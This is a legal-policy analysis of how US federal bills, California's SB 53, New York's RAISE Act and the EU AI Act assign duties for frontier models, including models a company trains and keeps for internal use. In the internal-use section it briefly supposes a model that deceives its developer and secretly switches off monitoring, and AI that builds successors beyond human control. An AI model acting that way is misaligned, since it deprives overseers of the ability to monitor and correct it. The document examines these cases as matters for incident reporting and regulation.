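The government has since become more demanding. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force in October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the task force has now given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It also suggests that the administration already expects, in effect, to approve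 advanced models before companies release them.

Congress has passed no law that requires these audits or approvals, and it is unclear what would happen to a company that refused. But a hyperscaler that sells cloud services to federal agencies, and needs federal permits and export licences for other parts of its business, has strong reasons to cooperate.

The Commerce Department has also used an older export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models because of their hacking abilities, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, which calls this use awkward. Representatives Lieu and Moran want developers to guarantee that they can shut a model down. Export law applies regardless of who owns the computers, so a hyperscaler could face the same treatment. However, it covers only technology that goes abroad or reaches foreign nationals, which may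 not happen when a company trains a model in its own American data centre. Export law also doesn't require the company to announce the training run.

| Federal measure | Binding? | Would officials learn of a training run on the company's own hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of January 2024 | Yes | Yes, if BIS had identified the company |
| Quarterly rule proposed in September 2024 | Never took effect | Yes, often before it began |
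| Federal reviews of frontier models | Voluntary | Only if the company took part |
| Outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | Legal force unclear | Perhaps, through the auditor |
| Export law | Yes | Not routinely |

### Could the federal government override state laws?

Under the Constitution, federal law can displace, or "preempt", state law. This applies to the Constitution itself, treaties, federal statutes and regulations that a statute authorises. A president can't preempt a state law simply by signing an order.

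That limits what Trump's order of 11 December 2025 could do. A month earlier, he had said the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI instead of 50 state regimes (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, instructed the White House's science office to recommend legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. It also told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered onerous.

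A lawsuit against SB 53 would have to show that it conflicts with the Constitution or with existing federal law. Congress has passed no statute on frontier models, so a claim that SB 53 conflicts with federal law would have little basis. The government could instead argue that California is regulating business in other states, or that it is forcing companies to speak by making them publish their frameworks. Those are serious arguments, but courts judge them law by law, and a ruling against SB 53 would not automatically decide whether New York's act is valid.

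The states went ahead with their AI laws despite Trump's order. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after he signed it. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 as planned and still applies. Illinois has adopted a similar law, SB 315. However, SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal incident-reporting requirement in place of the state's own.

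Congress could preempt state AI laws, but its attempts have repeatedly failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, preemption was also dividing the parties on children's online safety, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In June 2026, Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, concluded that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

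In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a compromise of that kind, a 260-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have given frontier developers federal duties much like those in the states, including transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In return, it would have imposed a three-year preemption of state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The law firm DLA Piper thought this language could preempt all three state laws on frontier developers (*Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

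Under the daily penalty, a hyperscaler that filed an incident report 20 days late could have faced up to $20 million, while under SB 53 it might face a single penalty of at most $1 million.

Supporters of a single federal law argue that companies shouldn't have to follow many sets of rules for one model. This argument is stronger for AI development than for most industries, because a developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also points to signs that governments agree on the basic method of making companies adopt and publish safety frameworks. If the states already agree, a federal version of that requirement would change little for companies or the public.

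Opponents worry about what the states would give up. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would preempt state laws so broadly that the bill would do more harm than good as written. His objection seems right because the field changes so quickly. When SB 53's definition of an incident proved too narrow in July 2026, California could consider amending it. Under the draft, the state might have had to wait three years or persuade Congress.

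### The FRONTIER Act in July

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, and the House referred it to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The July version shows in detail how a federal law could treat a hyperscaler's own training runs.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer much as SB 53 does, with the same compute threshold and regardless of who owns the computers. The Commerce Department could raise this threshold by regulation but not lower it, so it could not extend the definition to developers who reach the same capabilities with less compute.

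The bill's heavier duties depend on a developer's spending as well as its revenue. A developer counts as "large" if, over the preceding 36 months, it and its affiliates had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The spending test would exclude a rich company that had trained only one relatively cheap frontier model. SB 53 would treat that company as a large frontier developer on its revenue alone.

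The bill's spending test includes amounts that a company has "capitalized", meaning recorded in its accounts as long-term assets instead of immediate expenses. Without this, the test could easily have favoured companies that own their hardware, since they pay no rent for it. If a hyperscaler spends $8 billion on a data centre purely for training its own models, the whole sum should count. The treatment is less clear for a data centre that trains the company's models for half the year and serves cloud customers for the rest. The bill counts spending "attributable to" AI development, so the company would presumably have to divide the cost, and it would have some freedom in choosing how.

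Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that go beyond the state laws in several ways. A large developer would have to:

- publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements
- pay for an independent audit of its compliance every year
- register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security
- report catastrophic risks from its models, including risks from internal use.

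A very large developer would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the government. The IVO could see the company's unredacted records at any time, and would judge whether the company had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the benefits to outweigh it. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The summary lists no duty to announce a training run, but a hyperscaler's IVO should find out about one from the company's records, without any help from a cloud supplier.

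The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made fresh findings to renew it. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The penalty for disobeying an order could reach $10 million per violation per day. An order could stop a training run in a company's own data centre, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act allows. The bill would also make these orders the only federal means of restricting a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so the Commerce Department could no longer use export law for that purpose.

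The July bill also widened the definition of a critical safety incident, so that theft of weights and loss of control would both count even if nobody was hurt. Under that definition, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the attack on Hugging Face.

In exchange, states could not have imposed new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets, so "new" does not appear to exempt laws already in force. States would have lost their own rules on these subjects, but their attorneys general could have opted in to receive federal reports and sue for penalties under the stricter federal rules. SB 53's whistleblower section might have survived, because it concerns none of the three subjects.

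### The three bills in December

By early December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and his co-authors call the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts the strongest and most comprehensive AI bills to date. All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws.

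| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who examines the model | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Main control | Power to block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Federal safety standards and power to block release |
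| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |
| Training on the company's own hardware | Covered, if July's definition of a developer remains | Covered at the latest when the company seeks to release the model | Covered, including before internal use |

The FRONTIER Act is now the least prescriptive of the three. Obernolte led the July version with Trahan but is not formally a sponsor of the new one, though he and Trahan are still talking.

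The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system. A hyperscaler would need approval to release an advanced model even if it had used only its own chips, and an evaluator would examine the model first. As Hashim and colleagues describe the Act, approval comes before release, so a company could train a model on its own machines for months before it had to apply for approval.

The SAFE AI Act would extend oversight furthest into the data centre, by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models both before internal use and before release. An official working inside a hyperscaler could notice a very large computing job, much as a cloud supplier can notice a customer's, and would have no commercial reason to stay quiet. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would give that role to private organisations, which may be easier to staff but need firm rules to keep them independent of the companies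 they assess.

The draft would also allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to make companies set limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the "inputs" to developing frontier models. Compute is the easiest of these inputs to measure, so this could amount to a cap on the compute used in a training run. A cloud contract would help show whether a company that rents compute had kept to the cap, but officials would need access to a hyperscaler's internal usage records to check its compliance.

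Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the SAFE proposal as a minimum that states could exceed. Maloy said it would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. A hyperscaler would therefore have to follow the federal rules and any stricter state ones, and a single training run could create duties under federal, California, New York and EU law. The December 2025 order was meant to prevent that patchwork. Companies could fairly complain about duplicate paperwork, though a federal agency could reduce it by accepting the same documents as the states.

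The draft's main weakness is that most of it would take effect slowly. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would begin only after 18 months, which would be June 2028 if the President signed the bill today. By comparison, BIS sent out its 2024 survey less than three months after Biden's order because it already had the power to ask for the information.

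None of the three bills is close to becoming law. The SAFE draft has one Republican backer and the others have none. In October some Democrats feared that Republicans would push their own bill through before the newly elected Congress met. The July FRONTIER Act, which has a preemption clause, could have been that bill. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which makes a bill that overrides the states less likely. Any new law would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

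## If several companies take part in a training run, which one owes the duty?

A large training run can involve a laboratory that designs the model, a cloud company that owns the chips and another company that sells the finished product. The legal definitions depend on what each company does with the model, and none refers to who owns the hardware. That is enough to identify which company owes the duty in most ordinary cases, but the definitions are less clear about corporate groups, joint projects and companies that build on someone else's model.

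### The wording of each test

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. The same person must also have used, or intend to use, enough computing power on it to meet the 10^26 threshold. The New York State Senate's amended text repeats this definition word for word.

The federal rule that BIS proposed would have covered anyone "conducting" a training run of more than 10^26 operations. It defined a training run broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, but did not define "conducting".

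Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider of a general-purpose model is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and also places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not customers pay.

A cloud company that rents out chips therefore does not become the developer, because its customer uses them to train the model. Similarly, when a company uploads its model to an online repository, the guidelines still treat that company, not the repository's owner, as the provider.

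It is harder to tell which company owes the duty when the cloud company does some of the work. Suppose a hyperscaler's engineers adapt the software that spreads a laboratory's training run across 100,000 chips, then restart the run whenever it fails. In everyday English, they are helping to conduct it. But the laboratory chose the data and the design and keeps the weights, so under every test the duty still falls most naturally on the laboratory. If the hyperscaler also helped to design the model and kept a copy to sell, the two companies would look more like joint developers.

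A company can also pay a contractor to train a model. In the EU, the customer is the provider if it places the model on the market. The proposed federal rule would have covered the contractor, which conducts the run. California and New York might cover both, since the contractor trained the model and the customer arguably "initiated" the training. However, to be covered, the customer must also have used the computing power or intend to use it, and it is unclear whether paying for a contractor's compute counts as using it.

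### Four common arrangements

The table assumes that the finished model exceeds the relevant compute threshold, is sold in the EU, and has enough connection with California and New York for their laws to apply.

| Arrangement | California and New York | Proposed federal rule | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hyperscaler trains in its own data centre | The hyperscaler | The hyperscaler, for both the run and the cluster | The hyperscaler |
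| A laboratory rents from a hyperscaler | The laboratory | The laboratory for the run, the hyperscaler for the cluster | The laboratory |
| A subsidiary trains on its parent's hardware | The subsidiary, with the group's revenue counted | The subsidiary for the run, the parent for the cluster | Whichever company develops the model, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name |
| A hyperscaler further trains another company's open model | The hyperscaler if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations; unclear if only the combined total does | The hyperscaler if its own run exceeds 10^26 operations | The hyperscaler, normally only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute |

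A hyperscaler could use the same building and chips to train its own model in January and a laboratory's model in June, but it would be the developer of only its own model.

### Group revenue and the affiliate rule

A hyperscaler could not keep its AI researchers below the $500 million revenue test in California or New York by putting them in a subsidiary that earns very little, because both states add in the revenue of the subsidiary's affiliates. An affiliate is any person that directly or indirectly controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. This includes parents, subsidiaries and sister companies.

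Suppose a subsidiary that earns $20 million a year trains a frontier model, and its parent earns $300 billion a year. The subsidiary is a large frontier developer and owes the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework. The parent owes no duties unless it has trained a frontier model itself.

If the duty falls on a subsidiary, it could be awkward to carry out, because the subsidiary's framework must cover the security of unreleased weights that the parent's technicians look after in the parent's data centre. SB 53's whistleblower section raises a similar problem. It prohibits retaliation by a frontier developer, so if the parent employs the safety staff and dismisses one of them for speaking out, the parent could argue that the section doesn't apply to it.

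Neither state defines "control". In American business law the word usually means the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through shares, a contract or other means. A majority owner almost always has that power. A hyperscaler with 30% of a laboratory's shares, a seat on its board and a contract to supply all its computing might or might not have it. This matters only if the laboratory's own revenue is $500 million or less. A laboratory with revenue of $200 million would be a large frontier developer if the hyperscaler controlled it. Otherwise it would need no framework and face no civil penalty.

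SB 53 combines affiliates' revenue but not their compute. Suppose one subsidiary uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the main training run, then passes the model to a sister company, which uses 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 exceeds the 10^26 threshold for a frontier model, but neither company reached it alone, and their parent trained nothing. Under a literal reading of the act, none of the three is a frontier developer. A court would probably resist that result, since the act requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes.

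New York has a better answer because the RAISE Act defines a "person" to include a joint venture or a "group of persons acting in concert", so the two subsidiaries could together count as one person. California's SB 53 doesn't define "person". The state's Department of Technology could use its annual review of the definitions to recommend counting affiliates' compute.

### When one company trains the model and another sells it

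Some corporate groups employ their researchers through one company, own their data centres through another and sign customer contracts through a third. Under the laws now in force, owning the data centres does not affect which company owes the duty. The question is harder when one company trains the model and another sells it.

California and New York require a transparency report from a frontier developer when it makes a model available to a third party. If one company in a group trains a model and hands it to a sister company to sell, it is unclear whether either owes the report. The sales company is not a frontier developer, because it has trained nothing. The training company owes the report if its sister company is a third party, because the handover then counts as deployment. Otherwise, the group could argue that nobody owes it. Neither law defines "third party". The group's argument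 seems weak, because it would let any developer avoid the report by setting up a sales subsidiary, but clearer drafting would have ruled it out.

In New York, only a large frontier developer has to file a disclosure statement, but the penalty applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" partly in the state without a current statement on file. This might include a sales subsidiary, or even a hyperscaler that offers a laboratory's model through its cloud service, if the laboratory hasn't filed. The penalty could also be read more narrowly, as a way to enforce the filing duty that applies only to those who owe it. The act doesn't define "large frontier model", which makes it harder to tell which reading is right.

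Buying a finished model does not make the buyer a frontier developer in either state, because the buyer did not train it. If a hyperscaler bought a laboratory's weights and used them unchanged, the laboratory would still be the frontier developer. If the hyperscaler bought the whole laboratory, the laboratory would become its affiliate.

In the EU, a parent that has its subsidiary develop a model and then sells it under the parent's name is the provider. The Commission's guidelines give no example for a group in which one company develops the model, a second sells it and a third owns the trademark. The Digital Omnibus confirms that one group can contain several providers. Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), the AI Office supervises an AI system when its provider and the model's provider are different companies in the "same undertaking", an EU term for a single economic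 unit. The amended Act therefore uses "undertaking" for the group and "provider" for the company that owes the duties. A hyperscaler might cite this distinction to argue that the Commission should calculate a fine from the subsidiary's turnover alone.

### Joint training

When several organisations develop a model for a consortium and the consortium places it on the market, the guidelines usually treat the coordinator as the provider, though the consortium itself may be the provider, depending on the facts. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a law firm's commentary, gives the same interpretation.

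Partnerships between two companies may not fit this pattern. Suppose a hyperscaler and a laboratory train a model together, own it jointly and each sell it under their own name. Both have developed the model and placed it on the market, so on a literal reading both are providers, and each would have to notify the Commission. The guidelines don't discuss this case.

California's compute test is difficult to apply to the same project. If the joint run takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, a court could count all of them toward each company, which would make both companies frontier developers. It could instead split the total evenly, in which case each company used 6 × 10^25 and neither is a frontier developer. The first approach seems more workable, because a run has no obvious division when one partner supplies the chips and the other the researchers. It also fits better with the instruction to construe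 SB 53 liberally.

In New York, the companies could count as a single person, but the act does not specify which of them must file an incident report within 72 hours. They could settle this by contract, but the contract wouldn't bind the state.

The RAISE Act also preserves a large frontier developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident. If thieves stole a developer's model weights from a hyperscaler's data centre and people died as a result, the developer could argue that the hyperscaler's security was to blame, but it would still have to report the incident.

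### The EU rule for modified models

Many companies adapt models that others have trained, and the Commission did not want all of them to become providers. Its guidelines say that a company that modifies another's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, treats significant change as the core test and the one-third figure as a rule of thumb.

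If a hyperscaler uses 6 × 10^25 operations to further train an open model that was originally trained with the same amount, it becomes a provider, because it has used more than a third of the original compute (2 × 10^25). The original model posed systemic risk, so the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the hyperscaler must send its own notification. Under SB 53, as explained earlier, it is unclear whether the same hyperscaler is a frontier developer.

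If the hyperscaler can't reasonably find out the original compute and can't estimate it, the limit is instead a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. A hyperscaler that used 5 × 10^24 operations on the model above would exceed the 3.3 × 10^24 limit but be well under the limit based on the original compute, so it has a good reason to estimate that figure.

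A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model need only describe the modification in its technical documentation, and its copyright policy and training summary need only cover the data it added. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the company must also assess and reduce that risk, because the Commission thinks the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

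The one-third test never applies to the original provider, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out. If a hyperscaler doubles the compute used to train its own model, the Commission will still regard it as the same model, even if another company does the work on the hyperscaler's behalf. A subsidiary that further trains its parent's model will often be acting on the parent's behalf, though perhaps not if it does so for a product of its own.

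Sometimes it isn't obvious who has modified a model. A bank might pay to fine-tune a laboratory's model through a hyperscaler's cloud service without receiving the weights. The Commission would decide such a case on its facts, and control of the weights may be an important factor, which would weigh against treating the bank as the modifier.

The Commission made the limit relative because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more compute. This is fair to companies that work with models of different sizes, but it has odd results for hyperscalers. For an open model trained with 3.6 × 10^26 operations, the limit is 1.2 × 10^26. A hyperscaler could add 1.1 × 10^26 operations, enough to make it a frontier developer in California, without meeting the EU's indicative test.

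Capability also doesn't rise in proportion to compute. An outside company that improved an open model with as little compute as DeepSeek used to improve R1 would stay below the one-third limit. The Commission could still find that the company had made a significant change, but a company deciding whether it is a provider will probably rely on that limit.

A model can also cross the 10^25 threshold apparently without any company having to notify the Commission. Suppose a laboratory releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and a hyperscaler adds 2 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25. The laboratory's own model is below the threshold, and the hyperscaler's addition is only 22% of the original compute, too little to make it a provider under the indicative test. The Commission could respond that crossing the threshold is itself a significant change in systemic risk. The guidelines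 don't explain whether a company that modifies a model several times must add together the compute from each round.

The European Commission says in its FAQ that it expects companies that modify a model to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The guidelines describe the rule as mainly forward-looking because few modifications were large enough to meet it in July 2025. They add that the approach may change as companies use more compute to modify models.

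### When the trainer is outside the United States

The proposed federal rule applied to a "covered U.S. person", which included any company organised under American law, along with its foreign branches. A branch is part of the same company, while a foreign subsidiary is a separate company under foreign law. If a hyperscaler had trained a model through an Irish branch, it would have had to report the run. An Irish subsidiary would not have had to, although the American parent would still have reported the cluster if the parent had acquired it. A group that let the subsidiary both buy the cluster and conduct the run could have avoided both reports. (The definition also covered individual American citizens, but it would be a stretch to hold that an engineer employed by the subsidiary was personally conducting the run.)

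The state laws would probably reach that subsidiary more easily, because neither requires the developer to be American. New York's act could even cover a foreign laboratory with no office or customers in the state, if the laboratory released a frontier model's weights and New Yorkers ran the model. Collecting a penalty from such a company could be difficult.

The EU's rules still cover providers based elsewhere, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. They can also cover a company that supplies its model only outside the EU. If a customer builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the original company counts as the provider under the guidelines, unless it has clearly and unequivocally ruled out distribution and use in the EU.

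If a developer has excluded the EU from a model's licence and a customer sells a product based on the model there anyway, the customer becomes the model's provider. For example, an American hyperscaler might license a model to a Canadian software company on terms that exclude the EU, and the Canadian company might still sell an application based on it in Paris. The Canadian company would then owe a provider's duties for a model it didn't train, including the duty to document a training run that only the hyperscaler can describe.

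## Do the duties reach a model that a company keeps for its own use?

Most of the duties in California and New York cover a model that a company keeps for its own use, although neither state requires a public report on the model itself. In the EU, the answer depends on one exclusion in the AI Act's definitions and a few sentences of a recital, and lawyers disagree about what each means.

Companies often use a model themselves before they sell it. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, according to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). The paper also cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that companies' best internal models in early 2026 were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. Staff may get a less restricted version than customers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026)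 describes "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal systems with permission to read a company's code, change it and launch new training runs.

Suppose a hyperscaler trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 of its own H100 chips. At 40% utilisation this takes about 87 days, so a run that starts on 1 January 2027, the day New York's act takes effect, ends in late March. From 1 April 2027 to 31 March 2028, engineers in California, New York and Dublin use the model through an internal coding tool to write software for the company's products and to help build its next model. The company never offers the model to outsiders.

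| Duty | Owed to | When, in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Framework that covers internal use | The public | In place when training starts |
| Disclosure statement | New York's office | On file before the company develops or uses the model in New York |
| Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's office | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
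| Critical safety incident reports | The same two offices | Within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |
| Transparency report | The public | Not owed |
| EU notification | European Commission | By mid-January 2027, by mid-April 2027 or never, depending on the reading |
| Notice under the proposed federal rule | Bureau of Industry and Security | July or October 2026, if the rule had taken effect |

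### California and New York

In both states, a company "deploys" a frontier model only when it gives a third party access to it. The company's own engineers are not a third party, so the company does not have to publish a transparency report if only they use the model. Contract programmers might count as third parties. The definition excludes those who help to develop the model, but it has no exception for those who use the model to write other software.

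The framework is then the only public document that covers the model, and it need not mention the model by name. It must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper point out that neither statute defines "extensively", which could refer to the length or volume of use, or to how much the company relies on the results. A year of daily use by engineers is surely extensive, but a 20-person trial of a half-trained version might not be, even though a model that can start training runs could do a lot of damage with that few users.

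The incident reporting rules are the same for an internal model as for a released one. Of the four kinds of critical safety incident, a model deceiving its developer seems the most likely to occur when a company uses the model for its own coding. Suppose that on 10 May 2027 engineers discover that the model has switched off some of the company's monitoring and disguised the change. If this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, the company must report it to New York by 13 May and to California by 25 May. If the model had instead openly broken into another company's servers and nobody was hurt, the company could probably argue that it didn't have to report the incident to either state.

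The summaries are the only duty the states wrote specifically for internal use, and the states differ on who controls the timing. In California, a company can replace the three-month interval with another "reasonable" schedule by telling the Office of Emergency Services in writing, without the office's consent. In New York, the company has to request a different schedule and the state's office has to agree.

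Suppose the hyperscaler finishes an assessment on 25 March 2027, just before its engineers start using the model, and wants to send summaries once a year, on 1 March. California would then receive this one on 1 March 2028, about eleven months after the engineers started using the model. The state's Attorney General could argue that a yearly schedule is unreasonable for a model that changes every week, but would have to persuade a court. New York's office could simply refuse the schedule. If the company then wrote quarterly summaries for New York, it could easily send California copies, but SB 53 would not require it to.

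Both laws require a summary of "any assessment", so a company that made no assessment in a given quarter apparently has nothing to send. Neither law sets how often a company must assess its models. A company that promised monthly tests in its framework would be bound to run them, but a promise to test again after a "significant" increase in capability would bind it much less, because the company would decide what was significant.

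That discretion matters more for an internal model, which may change a little every day without a release to mark a new version. Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March it may have a substantially different system, although no single change was large enough to require disclosure under the company's own criteria.

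Officials must keep the summaries confidential, but New York's office may pass them to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. SB 53 lets California officials pass on incident reports and employees' reports, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. The law also allows access only to staff with a specific need to know. California's Attorney General, the only official who can sue over a misleading summary, might therefore not normally see one. The public won't see the summaries in either state, although New York's annual report, which begins in 2028, can include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

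A company can also avoid New York's act more easily with an internal model than with a publicly sold chatbot, which it could hardly keep out of the state. The act covers this model because of the hyperscaler's New York engineers. If the hyperscaler did all the development elsewhere and blocked access from its New York offices, it would have no duties under the act for that model.

### Is internal use "placing on the market" in the EU?

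This training run is thirty times the European threshold, so the company would normally have to notify the Commission by mid-January 2027. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with the large pre-training run and a provider's duties apply throughout that life.

But the definition of a general-purpose model in the European Commission's *Article 3* excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. If that covered every model in training, no company would have to give the early notice. The two provisions are consistent if a company that plans to sell a model must notify early, while the exclusion applies only to models that never leave research. This hyperscaler has no plan to sell, so its duty to notify depends on whether its own use of the model counts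 as placing it on the market.

The Act defines "placing on the market" as the first supply of a model or system for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. A separate term, "putting into service", includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union", but applies only to AI systems, meaning a model together with the software and permissions that let it do things. The hyperscaler's coding tool is a system in this sense. Article 2, whose text the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces, applies the Act to companies that put systems into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market.

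On a literal reading, the hyperscaler owes no notice because it has only put a system into service. Pistillo sets out this argument in detail but finds the counterarguments more persuasive. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, likewise treats general-purpose models as the part of the question that remains somewhat uncertain in its summary of Pistillo's work.

The case for coverage rests mainly on recital 97, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Under the recital, a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Companies usually have to build a model into a system before their staff can do much with it, so Pistillo concludes that few useful internal models would fall outside the duties. Kwon and Casper also accept that internal models can be covered this way. On this reading, the model counts as placed on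 the market on 1 April 2027, when the Dublin engineers start using the coding tool, and the company would have to notify the Commission by 15 April at the latest. If the company already planned that use in January, the Commission could argue that it should have notified then.

Recital 97 also has an exception for a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A hyperscaler might claim this exception for a coding tool. But under the recital, models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, lists the absence of systemic risk as one of three conditions for the exception. This model would fail that condition, because the Act presumes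 that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has systemic risk.

"Always" probably removes the exception for internal processes but still requires the model to be placed on the market. An even broader reading could cover such models from the first day of pre-training, even if nobody ever uses them. That would fit the Commission's view of when a model's life begins, but it would leave the research exclusion with no effect on the largest models, and the recital repeats that exclusion in its next sentence.

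Pistillo considers another argument for coverage, that "commercial activity" includes a company's use of a model in its own business. An EU regulation on deforestation defines the phrase roughly that way, and the Commission's guidelines list a model used for "internal processes" as an example of placing on the market, though the example presumably has to be read with recital 97's exception. Pistillo doubts that this reading fits the natural meaning of "placing on the market", and it would erase most of the difference between that term and "putting into service".

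The recital 97 argument is vulnerable because EU judges use recitals to interpret a law's articles, not to override them, and Article 2 does not mention "putting into service" in its wording on models. The best reply concerns the Act's purpose. Pistillo argues that if internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them were exempt, the Act would cover a company's internal systems when they ran on weaker, specialised models but not when they ran on its most capable ones. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended that difference.

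### Does it matter what the staff use the model for?

Recital 97 describes the research exclusion more narrowly than Article 3 does, as covering models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. The hyperscaler's model writes software for products that the company sells, which is more than research. If the engineers used it only to build its successor, the company could fairly say that it was only doing research and development. But many of the people who want internal models regulated worry most about that use, because AI that designs and trains its own successors could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results.

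Article 2(6) separately exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for *scientific* research. Another recital contrasts this with "product-oriented" research. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which treats scientific research as controlled work with less than a tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research under REACH includes scaling up a production process. By analogy, training a small model to misbehave so that researchers can study it would be scientific research. Making chips run more efficiently in training or building a commercial successor would be product-oriented.

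The analogy isn't perfect. Pistillo concedes that the Large Hadron Collider is scientific research on an enormous scale, and EU data-protection law interprets scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. A hyperscaler would certainly cite that. But the word "sole" makes the exemption very hard to claim for a model that engineers use every day to write product code.

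Location could matter as much as purpose. The recital 97 route depends on "own use in the Union", so a company that gave the model only to staff in the United States would have a good argument that it had put nothing into service in Europe. Article 2 also covers AI systems whose *output* is used in the EU, for example when an American team sends AI-written code to Dublin, but the duty to notify falls on providers of models rather than systems. Pistillo considers the meaning of "in the Union" unsettled.

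In the case described, with engineers in Dublin and software for sale, the better reading seems to be that the duties apply. That reading is much weaker if only American staff use the model, and only for research. Christoph Winter, general editor of a new legal commentary on these provisions, writes in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". The Commission will base its enforcement on its own guidelines, so a cautious company would notify in January.

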